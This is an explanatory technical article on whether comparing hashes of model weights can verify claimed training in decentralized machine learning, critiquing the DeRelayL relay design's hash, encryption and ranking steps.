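# Verifying Claimed Training in Decentralized Systems by Comparing Model Hashes

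## Hashes, model weights and untrusted trainers

Decentralized training means building one machine-learning model on computers that belong to many people and organizations and work together over the internet. Some projects choose their participants in advance, while others let anyone join and reward strangers with money or a copy of the model. An open project has to decide whether a participant who reports having trained the model did any training at all. One proposed check compares hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes unpredictably when any part of the file changes. The project hashes the model it handed out and the model that came back, and accepts the claim of training if the two hashes differ.

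The *trainer* is the party that receives a model, claims to train it and returns a result. A *verifier* is anyone who checks that claim. Depending on the system, the verifier may be the model's owner, a committee member, or one of the many computers that maintain a shared public ledger.

### Models and training steps

For practical purposes, a trained model is a large file of numbers called *weights*. A fixed sequence of multiplications and additions combines the weights with an input, such as the start of a sentence, to produce an output, such as a guess at the next word. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) presents a language model with about 72 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the file is roughly 144 gigabytes.

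Training begins with random weights, or with weights that somebody has already trained, and changes them in many small steps. A single step runs as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of examples from the training data. In the Covenant run, each participant's batch held 192 passages of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. It runs the model on the batch and computes the *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's outputs fall from the right ones.
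3. It computes the *gradient*, which gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly.
4. The *optimizer*, a rule for turning gradients into changes, shifts each weight a little in the direction that should lower the loss.
5. The shifted weights are the new model, and the next step starts from them.

With the simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, the new weight equals the old weight minus the gradient times a small number called the learning rate. A weight of 0.5000 with a gradient of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.4980. Most large runs use more complex optimizers. AdamW, which Covenant's participants ran on their own machines, also keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight, which affect the next update. These averages make up the optimizer state. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one point in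 training. Continuing or repeating the run from that point also requires the optimizer state.

A training run is therefore a chain of checkpoints, each computed from the one before. To recompute a checkpoint, a second party needs more than the previous weights. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) also lists the order of the data batches, the learning rate and its schedule, the loss function and any other settings. Even with all this information, the recomputed weights may not match, because the same starting weights and batch order can lead to very different final weights on different GPUs, the processors that do most training.

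### Why strangers train a shared model

Large models are normally trained in datacenters where thousands of identical processors exchange data over very fast links. Few organizations can afford such a datacenter. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that this arrangement leaves idle the GPUs owned by universities, independent researchers and other individuals. These GPUs differ in speed, drop out without notice, and have internet connections about a thousand times slower than a datacenter's links. The *Agora* system pooled 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, and trained a model of 8.6 billion weights in 40 days, despite 669 arrivals and 607 departures during the run. It processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a conventional cluster would have.

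The Covenant run had a higher hardware requirement, at least eight high-end datacenter GPUs per participant. At least 70 participants contributed over the course of the run. The resulting model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally in 2023. It scored lower than LLaMA-2-70B on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, at 80.6% against 84.3%. The model is far behind the best models of 2026, but it shows that an open group can train a large and useful model.

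*DeRelayL* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by ownership as well as cost. It objects that ordinary people produce much of the data behind large models but own none of the results. If a company publishes its weights for free, nobody earns anything by keeping the model up to date. The paper proposes a relay in which participants train the model one after another, and only those who contribute get to keep it.

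What a trainer holds depends on how the project divides the work. In the proposed relay, a trainer receives the whole model, and Covenant's participants also held whole copies. Each Covenant participant ran 30 optimizer steps on its assigned data, then uploaded a heavily compressed record of how its weights had changed. The system averaged these records to produce the next shared model. In Agora, each machine holds one slice of the model, and nobody holds all of it.

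A dishonest trainer may want payment, the model itself, or influence over the model. Training uses electricity and ties up expensive hardware, so a reward collected without training is nearly all profit. An owner who wants help with training must usually send the weights before any work begins, so a trainer can keep them and do nothing. A participant who takes the reward or the model without doing the training is a *free-rider*. A trainer can also gain influence, because whatever it returns may end up in a model that other people use. A saboteur seeks this influence and, unlike a free-rider, may be willing to do the training, using data chosen to damage the model or steer its behavior.

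Projects already defend against all three. Agora slices the model so that no one participant can take it. Covenant's software scored the submissions, dropped those that looked copied or poor, and rescaled the rest so that no oversized update could dominate the average. On average, 24.4 participants submitted work at each step, and 16.9 had their work included. The system capped each round at 20 contributors and deliberately kept a few in reserve, so the gap does not measure cheating. Some bad results also have innocent causes. As Jia and colleagues note, a worker in a distributed run can stop performing the required steps at any time without warning, and a project with no means of verification has no real defence against this either.

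### Hash functions

A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, called the file's hash. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US standards agency, lists the approved ones. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the h flips a single bit in the usual encoding, and the hash then begins 185f8db3. A 144-gigabyte model gets a hash of the same length, and changing one bit in one weight changes that hash just as thoroughly. How much two hashes differ therefore doesn't show how much the files differ.

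NIST expects three properties of an approved hash function:

- *Preimage resistance*: given only a hash, nobody can feasibly find a file that produces it.
- *Second-preimage resistance*: given a file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash.
- *Collision resistance*: nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same hash.

Different files with the same hash must exist, since there are more possible files than possible hashes. The properties describe how hard such files are to find. Cryptographers measure this difficulty in bits, where a strength of *n* bits means that an attacker should expect to need about 2ⁿ attempts. SHA-256 has a preimage strength of 256 bits and a collision strength of 128 bits. Collisions take fewer attempts because the attacker can match any file with any other. Even so, 2¹²⁸ is about 3 followed by 38 zeros. Second-preimage strength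 falls slightly as files get longer, but by NIST's formula it is still about 225 bits for a 144-gigabyte file.

Hash functions weaken over time. In 2011, NIST deprecated SHA-1, an older function with a collision strength below 80 bits. The weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic (2026) disclosed jointly with OpenAI in December 2026 do not seem to involve hash functions. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers that they affect certain elliptic curves, which are used for key exchange and signatures, and the US government's list of algorithms to look for includes no hash functions.

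### Commitments and Merkle trees

These properties make a hash useful as a *commitment*, a published value that fixes some data in advance. Suppose a trainer publishes the hash of a finished model on Monday and hands over the file on Tuesday. Anyone can hash the file, and if the result matches the published hash, the file is the one from Monday. Collision resistance stops the trainer from preparing two models with the same hash and choosing between them later. Second-preimage resistance stops anyone else from making a substitute for an honest trainer's file. Preimage resistance stops outsiders from recovering the weights from the hash, but if the data is easy to guess, such as a yes or a no, an outsider can hash each guess and look for a match. To prevent this, whoever publishes the hash adds a long random string to the data before hashing it.

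A commitment binds a trainer to particular bytes but does not show where they came from. The trainer can commit to random numbers as firmly as to a trained model.

A trainer who wants to commit to a whole run has many checkpoints to fix, and a verifier may want to look at only a few of them. A *Merkle tree* handles this with a single published hash. Take four checkpoints, C1 to C4, write H for the hash function, and let the plus sign mean joining two strings end to end:

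```
                  root = H(h12 + h34)
                 /                   \
       h12 = H(h1 + h2)         h34 = H(h3 + h4)
        /          \             /          \
  h1 = H(C1)   h2 = H(C2)   h3 = H(C3)   h4 = H(C4)
```

The trainer publishes only the root. When a verifier later asks for C3, the trainer sends it with two hashes, h4 and h12. The verifier hashes C3 to get h3, joins h3 with h4 and hashes the pair to get h34, then joins h12 with h34 and hashes again. If the result equals the published root, C3 is the checkpoint that the trainer originally fixed in the third position. A trainer who swapped C3 after publishing the root would need a hash collision somewhere along that path.

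Each doubling of the number of checkpoints adds only one hash to the proof, so the saving grows with the size of the tree. With 1,024 checkpoints, the verifier needs ten hashes, or 320 bytes, besides the checkpoint itself. The technique is well established outside machine learning. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees, and *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, 2021) describes how to prove in this way that a log contains a given entry.

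### What a blockchain adds

A commitment is useful only if its author cannot dispute when it appeared or quietly replace it. A *blockchain* is a ledger that many independent computers copy and extend together, one block of entries at a time. Each block contains the hash of the previous block, so a change to an old entry would alter every later hash, and the other computers would reject it. This gives the participants a public order of events that none of them controls alone. Duan and colleagues use this order to prevent participants from training on the test data. The hashes of the trained models go into one block, and the test data appear only in a later one. Blockchains can also hold money under rules that a program enforces, so a participant can lock up a *deposit* and lose it if the system finds cheating. In the relay proposal, the trainer's deposit exceeds the value of the model, so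 a trainer who takes the weights and disappears loses more than the model is worth. The owner also puts down a deposit, since an owner might send a fake model. The ledger cannot detect cheating itself, because models are too large to store on it and training happens elsewhere. The program returns or keeps a deposit according to the verdict the verifiers give it.

### Five claims about a returned model

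That verdict depends on what the trainer is claiming. "I trained the model" can stand for at least five claims, and each asks more of the evidence than the one before:

1. **The file changed.** The returned bytes are not the bytes that the trainer received.
2. **The model changed in a way that matters.** Its outputs differ from the old model's by more than a trivial amount, for better or worse.
3. **The model improved.** It does better on some task or data that the verifier cares about.
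4. **The trainer carried out the stated computation.** The trainer ran the promised number of steps, with the promised optimizer and settings.
5. **The trainer carried it out on the stated data, from the stated starting model.** The trainer did not substitute cheaper or doctored data, or begin from a different checkpoint.

The claims are ordered by difficulty, not strict logic. A trainer can run every promised step and still return a worse model because the learning rate was too high or the data were poor. A trainer can also return a better model without running any of the steps, by copying someone else's. Evidence for either the third or the fourth claim therefore does not settle the other. The techniques for verifying the last two claims are also the least mature. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists proof of learning, verification of training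 data and verification of computing workloads as three separate open problems.

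## The hash comparison in decentralized relay learning

The relay proposal DeRelayL makes the hash comparison an explicit step of its workflow. The comparison is one of several checks in the design, and its contribution depends on the others. Duan and colleagues first published the design in April 2025 in *IEEE Transactions on Mobile Computing*. They simulated the system's economy but trained no model, and they acknowledge that some of the techniques the system needs are not yet mature.

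### Eight problems

Duan and colleagues build the design around eight problems, numbered C1 to C8.

| | Problem | Answer in the design |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If everyone gets the model for free, nobody has a reason to train it. | Only people who train the model or help run the ledger receive it. |
| C2 | A trainer takes the model and does no training. | The trainer puts down a deposit worth more than the model. |
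| C3 | A model owner sends a fake model, or nothing. | The owner puts down a deposit too. |
| C4 | A trainer adds random noise to the model and claims to have trained it. | A random third party supplies data for testing the result. |
| C5 | Whoever tests the model could steal it. | The tester works with an encrypted copy. |
| C6 | Other participants can't tell whether a reported score is true. | The encrypted model and the test data are public, so anyone can repeat the test. |
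| C7 | A trainer trains on the test data. | The trainer fixes the model before the test data appear. |
| C8 | Trainers, testers and graders collude. | Honest participants abandon a dishonest block and continue the ledger without it. |

The answer to C5 is *fully homomorphic encryption*, which allows calculations on encrypted data. The result is also encrypted, and decrypting it gives the same result as calculating on the unencrypted data. Anyone can encrypt data with a *public key*, but decrypting it requires the matching *private key*. A verifier with only the public key could run an encrypted model on test questions without seeing the weights.

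### One round of the relay

The participants who extend the ledger are its *miners*. For each new block they race to solve a computational puzzle, and the winner writes the block and collects a reward. Nobody can predict the winner, which makes it harder to bribe the right miner in advance. A round of DeRelayL produces four blocks, for deposits, encryption, testing and settlement, with a separate race for each. It has 11 steps:

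1. **Auction.** The owners of last round's models look for trainers. Would-be trainers send sealed bids, stating how large a deposit they would put down. An owner picks the highest bidders, and each deposits the amount of the next bid down, except that the last one picked deposits its own bid. With bids of 10, 8 and 5 and room for two trainers, both winners deposit 8.
2. **Contract.** The owner and the trainer sign a contract that locks up both their deposits.
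3. **Deposit block.** They broadcast the contract, and a miner records it in the deposit block.
4. **Hand-over.** The owner sends the model to the trainer.
5. **Training.** The trainer trains it on data of its own.
6. **First hash.** The trainer broadcasts the hash of the new model as a claim to have finished the training.
7. **Hash comparison.** The miner of the encryption block looks up the old model's hash on the ledger and checks that Hash(old) ≠ Hash(new). The miner records the hashes that pass, together with a fresh public key.
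8. **Encryption.** The trainer encrypts the new model with that key.
9. **Second hash.** The trainer broadcasts the hash of the encrypted model. The miner of the testing block records it and, in the same block, publishes test questions with their correct answers.
10. **Outputs.** The trainer runs the plain model on the questions, then broadcasts its outputs and the whole encrypted model.
11. **Settlement.** The miner of the settlement block checks that the outputs came from the encrypted model, scores them and records the scores. The contracts then return the deposits behind the best models.

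Step 7 is the *hash-inequality check*. The miner who performs it also keeps the private key and can decrypt the new models once the trainers broadcast them. Duan and colleagues intend this access as a reward for publishing a working key, since a miner who published a random number instead would have nothing to decrypt.

### What the two hashes are for

Duan and colleagues claim only that the comparison in step 7 means the updated model "is at least different from the original one". This claim, that the file changed, is the weakest of the five a trainer might make.

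The hashes, mainly the second one, have a more important use in answering C7. The second hash enters the ledger in the same block as the test data. The trainer opens this commitment in step 10 by broadcasting the encrypted model, and in step 11 the settlement miner hashes that model and looks for a match. If the trainer has changed the model since seeing the test data, the hashes won't match.

The same concern explains why the design has so many blocks. Duan and colleagues argue that combining the encryption and testing blocks would reveal the test data before the trainers had finalized their models. Merging the testing and settlement blocks would let a single miner write the test and grade it.

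### Noise and the ranking of models

Duan and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of step 7. A dishonest trainer can change the hash by adding white noise (small random numbers) to the old weights. If the noise is faint enough, the model works about as well as before and also passes the later test. They write that such a "lazy worker" obtains a model with almost no effort.

Their remedy is to rank the models by test score and return deposits only for the top *K*. If a model misses the top *K*, its owner loses a deposit along with the trainer, so owners have a reason to choose trainers with a good record. Owners also earn a "citation reward" when a model trained from theirs reaches the top *K*. The authors concede that the ranking cannot filter out every lazy worker, because a noisy copy may score well by chance. They expect this to be rare, since honest training generally improves a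 model.

That expectation seems optimistic for this design. Duan and colleagues want each round to last only long enough to produce some improvement, so an honest trainer's lead over a noisy copy will usually be small. The test may also be small. Their simulation assumes 100 test cases, and on a test that size, a model that answers 70% of such questions correctly will typically score between about 65% and 75%. All the trainers face the same questions, which removes some but not all of this luck from the ranking. The ranking also always fills the top *K* places, so if most trainers send back noisy copies, some of those copies will rank high enough to recover their deposits.

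The simulation does not measure how often this would happen, because all its participants are honest. Of the 256 participants, 128 are available as miners and 128 as owners or trainers. Each owner takes on at most four trainers, and each trainer has a 90% chance of completing the training. The program then counts half of the completed models as top-ranked, without training or testing any. Under these assumptions, every participant ends up with a fairly recent model, and everyone's holdings of the system's currency grow at an increasing rate. This growth follows largely from the reward rule, which pays every earlier owner in a successful model's line of descent, back to the first block, so each success creates more coins than the last. Duan and colleagues, however, take the growth as a sign that people would keep participating.

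The simulation does show that the ranking can penalize honest trainers. An honest trainer has only a 45% chance of reaching the top half, and under the proposed rules the others would lose their deposits even if they had done all the work. The paper's separate analysis of payoffs includes a trainer who skips the training, but it assumes that this trainer always forfeits the deposit. It therefore leaves out the noisy copy that ranks well.

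### A hash that nobody opens

Step 7 can reveal something about the scored model only if someone confirms that the first hash is that model's hash, and no step of the workflow does this. After step 6, the trainer broadcasts the encrypted model and some outputs, but never the plain file. The settlement miner checks only the hash of the encrypted file, which has no usable relation to the hash of the plain one.

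This makes the comparison even easier to pass than the authors suggest. Instead of adding noise, a free-rider can publish 64 random characters as the "hash" of a new model, encrypt the old model unchanged, and submit that for scoring. The random characters will differ from the old hash, so step 7 succeeds even though no weights have changed. The old hash is no more reliable, since last round's trainer published it in the same way.

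Two parties could notice a mismatch. The miner of the encryption block could decrypt the submitted model, hash it and compare the result with the first hash. The workflow gives this miner the key but doesn't require the check. The trainers of the next round could also hash the plain model when they receive it, but by then the settlement has returned the deposits, and a model that nobody picks for further training never gets this check.

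The missing link also matters for collusion. A miner competing to write the testing block has to prepare the test data beforehand, and could show them to a friendly trainer. The trainer could train on the answers after step 7, then encrypt the improved model and submit its hash in time for the testing block. If that miner gets to write the block, the trainer receives an excellent score. Somebody who opened the first hash would discover the switch, but the pair could still cheat by sharing the test data before the trainer publishes any hash. The answer to C8 does not help much here, because honest participants can abandon a dishonest block only if they recognize it, and the ledger does not record private messages.

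### Comparing encrypted outputs

The settlement miner must also verify that the trainer's outputs came from the encrypted model. The correct answers are already public when the trainer submits the outputs, so without this check, a trainer could copy the answers and claim a perfect score.

In the workflow, the miner encrypts the trainer's outputs with the public key. The miner also encrypts the test questions and runs the encrypted model on them, which gives a second set of encrypted outputs. Duan and colleagues require the two sets of encrypted outputs, or *ciphertexts*, to be equal.

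Secure public-key encryption rules this out. Everybody has the public key, so if the same message always gave the same ciphertext, an eavesdropper could encrypt each likely message and look for a match. To prevent this, secure schemes mix fresh random numbers into every encryption, so two encryptions of the same message almost never match.

An early scheme by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, which encrypts one bit at a time, is simple enough to try by hand. Take the numbers 77 and 6 as the public key:

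- To encrypt a 0, pick a random number, square it, and keep the remainder after dividing by 77. The random number 5 gives 25.
- To encrypt a 1, multiply the square by 6 before dividing. The random number 2 gives 24, and the random number 3 gives 54.
- To compute on encrypted bits, multiply two ciphertexts and again keep the remainder. The result is an encrypted 1 if the two bits differ and an encrypted 0 if they are the same. Multiplying 24 (a 1) by 25 (a 0) gives 600, which leaves 61.

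The private key is the factorization of 77 into 7 and 11. Squares leave a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7 (or 0, if they are multiples of 7, which the scheme avoids). The ciphertext 25 leaves 4, so it encrypts 0. The ciphertexts 24, 54 and 61 leave 3, 5 and 5, so they encrypt 1. In practice the public number has hundreds of digits, and someone who cannot factor it has no known way to tell that 54 and 61 contain the same bit.

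The settlement miner is in that position, with a freshly encrypted output such as 54 and a computed one such as 61. The miner would reject honest trainers by applying the rule literally and accept copied answers by ignoring it. Subtracting one ciphertext from the other doesn't help, because matching outputs give an encryption of zero, which also can't be recognized without the private key.

Even someone with the private key should not expect an exact match. Encrypted neural networks often use the CKKS scheme, whose arithmetic is approximate. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to run language models, replacing some of the models' functions with polynomials. The decrypted outputs will then differ slightly from those of the plain model. Duan and colleagues acknowledge these errors when they discuss limitations, but the settlement step does not allow for them.

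The miner with the private key could fix this by decrypting the computed outputs and announcing whether they match. The others would then have to trust that miner or ask for a proof of correct decryption. The miner would also need to be careful about what to decrypt, since somebody could submit a piece of the encrypted model as a test output and receive the weights. *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes the wider problem. Homomorphic encryption has to let people alter ciphertexts in meaningful ways, and an attacker can exploit this to learn secrets unless the data's integrity is protected. The usual protections, such as digital signatures, conflict with the ability to compute on the ciphertexts.

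*DataSeal* (2024) points out that homomorphic encryption keeps data private but doesn't guarantee that anyone performed the right computation. DeRelayL partly addresses this in C6. Other participants can repeat the settlement miner's calculation on the same ciphertexts and should get the same encrypted outputs. This would confirm that the miner calculated correctly, but not that the outputs match the ones the trainer claimed.

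### What encrypted scoring costs

Duan and colleagues cite a figure that puts homomorphic computation at more than 10,000 times slower than ordinary computation on conventional hardware. They treat this slowdown as acceptable in their theoretical framework but list it as an obstacle in practice.

The technology has since become much faster. On one A100 GPU, You and colleagues run BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, in 24.6 seconds, compared with 602 seconds in earlier work. For Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, processing 128 encrypted tokens takes 94.5 seconds on one H100 GPU and 25.3 seconds on eight. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) generates text with the same model in just under 100 seconds per token. Without encryption, an H100 can read all of Llama-3-8B's weights from memory in about 5 milliseconds, and a pass over 128 tokens takes little longer, so encryption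 still slows a model of this size by a factor of around 10,000.

DeRelayL would probably need more computation than these numbers suggest, because both systems encrypt the user's text and leave the weights unencrypted, whereas DeRelayL needs to hide the weights. Its workflow also encrypts the test questions, which serves no purpose when the questions are public. But leaving them unencrypted would save work only in the model's first layer. After that, the intermediate results are encrypted as well as the weights, and multiplying two ciphertexts takes more computation than multiplying a ciphertext by a plain number.

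Even at the speed that You and colleagues report for one H100, 100 test cases of 128 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours per model. In the simulation, the number of trainers settles at about 85 per round, and about 77 of them complete their training. Scoring all 77 models would take the GPU over eight days, and every participant who wanted to verify the scores independently would need the same amount of GPU time. Each of them would also need copies of the encrypted models, which are much larger than the unencrypted ones. To reduce the traffic, Duan and colleagues suggest putting the files in shared storage and broadcasting only their addresses.

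Special hardware could change these figures. *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a demonstration chip performs the mathematical operations of homomorphic encryption 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core server processor. Duan and colleagues foresaw such accelerators but doubted that ordinary users, for whom the relay is meant, would have access to them.

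### Scoring without homomorphic encryption

The paper mentions two ways of avoiding encrypted scoring. The first is to admit only approved participants, who could send each other unencrypted models. A verifier could then hash the file, compare it with the first hash and run the test directly, which would repair both broken links. But every verifier would then have the weights, so the approval process would have to keep out anyone who might misuse them.

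The second is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Duan and colleagues suggest that a trainer could use one to prove a model's performance while keeping the weights secret. A proof that the trainer knows some model with these outputs would still not connect the first hash to the score. A stronger proof, that the model with the published hash produces these outputs on these questions, would make that connection, and the system could then drop the encrypted copy, the second hash and the comparison of ciphertexts. A trainer with a noisy copy could still produce a valid proof of this kind, because the statement being proved does not cover how the model was trained.

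## What unequal hashes prove and what they leave open

Suppose somebody repairs the relay design so that a verifier holds both the old and new models, hashes the two files and gets different hashes. This proves only that the files differ, and the proof holds however weak the hash function is.

### The logic of the comparison

A hash function always gives the same hash for the same file, so two different hashes cannot come from one file:

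- If *x* = *y*, then H(*x*) = H(*y*).
- Therefore, if H(*x*) ≠ H(*y*), then *x* ≠ *y*.

Even with a weak hash function, unequal hashes prove that two files differ. For example, suppose a hash function adds up the numbers in a file and keeps the last digit. The file (2, 5) gives 7 and the file (2, 6) gives 8, so the files must be different. But (3, 4) also gives 7, so a match means very little. Equal hashes are good evidence of equal files only if the hash function is collision-resistant. SHA-1 is no longer collision-resistant, and in 2017 researchers published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash.

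The verifier has to store and hash both models the same way. SHA-256 and SHA-512 give different strings for the same file, and a model saved in one large file has a different hash from the same model split across ten.

The hash-inequality check relies only on the fact that files with different hashes must be different, which is true even if the hash function is not cryptographically secure. A free-rider has no reason to attack the hash function, because a second file with the old model's hash would fail the check.

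A pass means little, because in practice every file except the original passes. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 112 billion bits, and the number of possible files of that size has about 34 billion digits. The check rejects only the original and any other file with the same hash. Only about one file in 10⁷⁷ shares that hash, and nobody knows how to find one.

A verifier mostly wants to know whether a pass makes honesty more likely. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a trainer is honest change as follows:

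odds after = odds before × P(pass | honest) / P(pass | free-rider)

Suppose a verifier initially believes there are four honest trainers for every free-rider. Nearly all honest trainers pass the hash check. If one free-rider in a hundred fails because they forgot to alter the file or didn't know about the check, a pass multiplies the odds that a trainer is honest by about 1/0.99, raising them from 4 to about 4.04.

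### Changing the hash without training

The easiest way to change a model's hash is to flip any one bit in its weights. Many models store their weights in *bfloat16*, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two) and seven for the fraction. Flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 turns it into about 0.504, which would have no noticeable effect on a large model. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns the same weight into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would probably ruin the model.

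A trainer can also change a model file's hash without changing any weights. Model files usually begin with a header that lists the names, sizes and number formats of the weights, often with room for free text. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, surveyed hundreds of published models by downloading only their headers. Adding a comment to the header changes the file's hash. So does saving 16-bit weights in a 32-bit format, which doubles the size of the file but preserves every value exactly. A project can prevent such changes from affecting the hash by hashing only the weights, in a fixed order and format. This is worth doing to avoid accidental mismatches, but a cheater can still change the hash by flipping one bit in a weight.

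A third method changes the weights substantially without changing what the model does. It works, for example, on a tiny network with one input *x* and two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies the input by a weight, adds a number called the bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is the sum of the two results, each multiplied by an outgoing weight.

| | Incoming weight | Bias | Outgoing weight |
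|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Neuron B | −1 | 4 | 5 |

The network computes 3 · max(0, 2*x* + 1) + 5 · max(0, −*x* + 4). For *x* = 1 the output is 9 + 15 = 24, and for *x* = 5 it is 33 + 0 = 33. A file that lists the incoming weights, then the biases, then the outgoing weights contains

2, −1, 1, 4, 3, 5.

Now list neuron B before neuron A. The file becomes

−1, 2, 4, 1, 5, 3.

All six numbers and the hash have changed. The outputs are 15 + 9 = 24 and 0 + 33 = 33, as before, because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general formula for a hidden layer of any width. In a wide layer, the new order of addition may change the last digits of an output through rounding, but nothing else.

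A layer with *d* neurons can be ordered in *d*! ways (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026). For 4,096 neurons, that number has about 13,000 digits. In networks that replace negative values with zero, neurons can also be rescaled without changing the output. For example, doubling neuron A's incoming weight and bias and halving its outgoing weight gives 1.5 · max(0, 4*x* + 2), which equals the original term for every *x*. Unlike reordering, rescaling doesn't work for every kind of neuron.

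Duan and colleagues worry about a fourth method, adding noise. This takes roughly one addition per weight, or 7 billion operations for a model with 7 billion weights. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token, two to run the model and four to compute the gradients. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on 10 million tokens therefore requires about

6 × 7 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations,

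or 60 million times as many. Generating the random numbers adds some work, perhaps tens of operations per weight, but the gap remains enormous. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible speed for an H100, the fine-tuning takes a little over 17 minutes. The noise takes a fraction of a second. One processor core can hash perhaps one or two gigabytes per second, so hashing the forgery takes longer than making it.

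For each token, honest training takes about six times as many operations as producing all the noise, regardless of the model's size. The computation saved by cheating therefore grows with the length of the promised run. Training on a trillion tokens would take about 6 trillion times as many operations as producing the noise.

Flipping one bit in the weights is enough to change the hash. Adding noise works better when the verifier also compares the weights, because a single changed weight would look suspicious, whereas noise changes most of them, as training often does.

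### Ancestors, siblings and unrelated files

The relay compares the returned model only with its immediate parent. Suppose a project has produced models M1 to M7 and hands out M7 for further training. A trainer who kept M5 can return it and pass the check, because its hash differs from M7's. The owner then pays for an older model. If M5 is only slightly worse than M7, a short test may not detect the difference.

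A trainer could also return a sibling, a model that someone else trained from M7 in the same round. This requires a leak or an accomplice, since the relay keeps new models encrypted. The sibling would pass the hash comparison and would probably also do well on a performance test, because someone did train it.

Unequal hashes don't prove that the returned file is a model. A photograph would also have a different hash from M7. Checking the file's size and format would rule out the photograph, but not a file of random numbers with the right header.

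A ledger lets the miner easily improve the check by comparing the new hash with every hash on record and rejecting any repeat. This would catch an exact copy of M5 and, if the trainers publish their hashes honestly, an exact copy of a sibling. It wouldn't catch a copy of either model with one bit changed.

### When honest training leaves the file unchanged

The comparison can also reject an honest trainer, though this is rare. It happens when every update is too small for the number format.

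The bfloat16 numbers closest to 1.0 are 0.99609375 and 1.0078125. If training adds 0.001 to a weight of 1.0, the exact result is 1.001, which rounds back to 1.0. Repeating this update a thousand times leaves the weight at 1.0 instead of 2.0. To avoid this, many training programs keep a *master copy* of the weights in a 32-bit format and round only the copy used to run the model. After four updates, the weight in the master copy is 1.004, just past the halfway point of 1.0039, so the rounded weight moves to 1.0078125.

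Some programs omit the master copy to save memory. In bfloat16, rounding then always erases an update smaller than 1/512 of the weight and may erase one of up to 1/256. Singh examined 12 open programs for training robot-control models and found that nine had a default or documented recipe that omits the master copy. Five of those nine train only small add-on modules, where updates of typical size survive. Singh also fine-tuned a small model, SmolVLA, and compared its weights before and after every hundredth step. Without a master copy, rounding erased 79–99% of the individual updates at the normal learning rate and at least 96% at a tenth of that rate. With a master copy, at most 0.2% of the weights stayed the same in a step.

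The losses persist over whole training runs. Singh examined 40 published versions of SmolVLA that other people had fine-tuned and found that a median of 22% of the sampled weights were bit-for-bit identical to the original model's.

The effect is especially strong in reinforcement learning, where a language model generates answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. Learning rates are low, so each step changes the weights very little. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that in five models with up to 7 billion weights, about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next, even though about 99% of the gradients were nonzero. Over eight steps, more than 98% still hadn't changed. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that by the eighth step of training a model with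 30 billion weights, a single update changed less than 0.56% of the bfloat16 weights but more than 99% of the 32-bit master weights.

None of these runs would fail a hash comparison. Even if only 0.5% of 30 billion weights change, that is 150 million weights, and a single changed weight is enough to make the hashes differ. The comparison would falsely reject a run only if rounding erased every update in the file, which is plausible only with a very short run, a tiny learning rate or an unusually coarse number format.

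*Ternary* models have such a format. They store most of their weights as −1, 0 or +1, together with some scaling factors. During training, each of these codes depends on a more precise hidden number and changes only when that number crosses a threshold. In *Lost in the bf16 Cast*, Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned a ternary model on school mathematics for 300 steps while keeping the hidden numbers in bfloat16. None of its roughly 2 billion codes changed, but its score rose by about 56 percentage points under a scoring rule that required a particular answer format. Much of this gain probably came from learning the format, because the score rose by only about 5 points under a looser rule, which could have been chance. Whatever the model learned must be in the scaling factors or the other weights outside the codes. A project would therefore have rejected this honest work if it hashed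 only the codes, but accepted it if it hashed the whole model.

Saving the model can also undo changes that training made. In another experiment, Sahai and colleagues fine-tuned a ternary model at a low learning rate with precise hidden numbers, then converted it with its developer's own software. The software first rounds the hidden numbers to bfloat16, and this rounding alone reversed 96% of the changes training had made from zero to a nonzero code. At the developer's much higher recommended learning rate, it reversed only 0.6%. A trainer should therefore hash the most precise version available, preferably with the optimizer state. That state usually includes a step count, so its hash will change even if no weight does, but a free-rider can change the step count too.

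### Why a minimum distance doesn't help

Comparing hashes cannot distinguish a flipped bit from a month of training, so a verifier cannot use it to require a larger change. The SHA-256 hashes of two different files typically differ in about 128 of their 256 bits, give or take 8, however similar the files are. This is deliberate, because hash functions exist to check a message's integrity, as Barker explains in *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)*, and for that purpose the smallest alteration matters as much as the largest.

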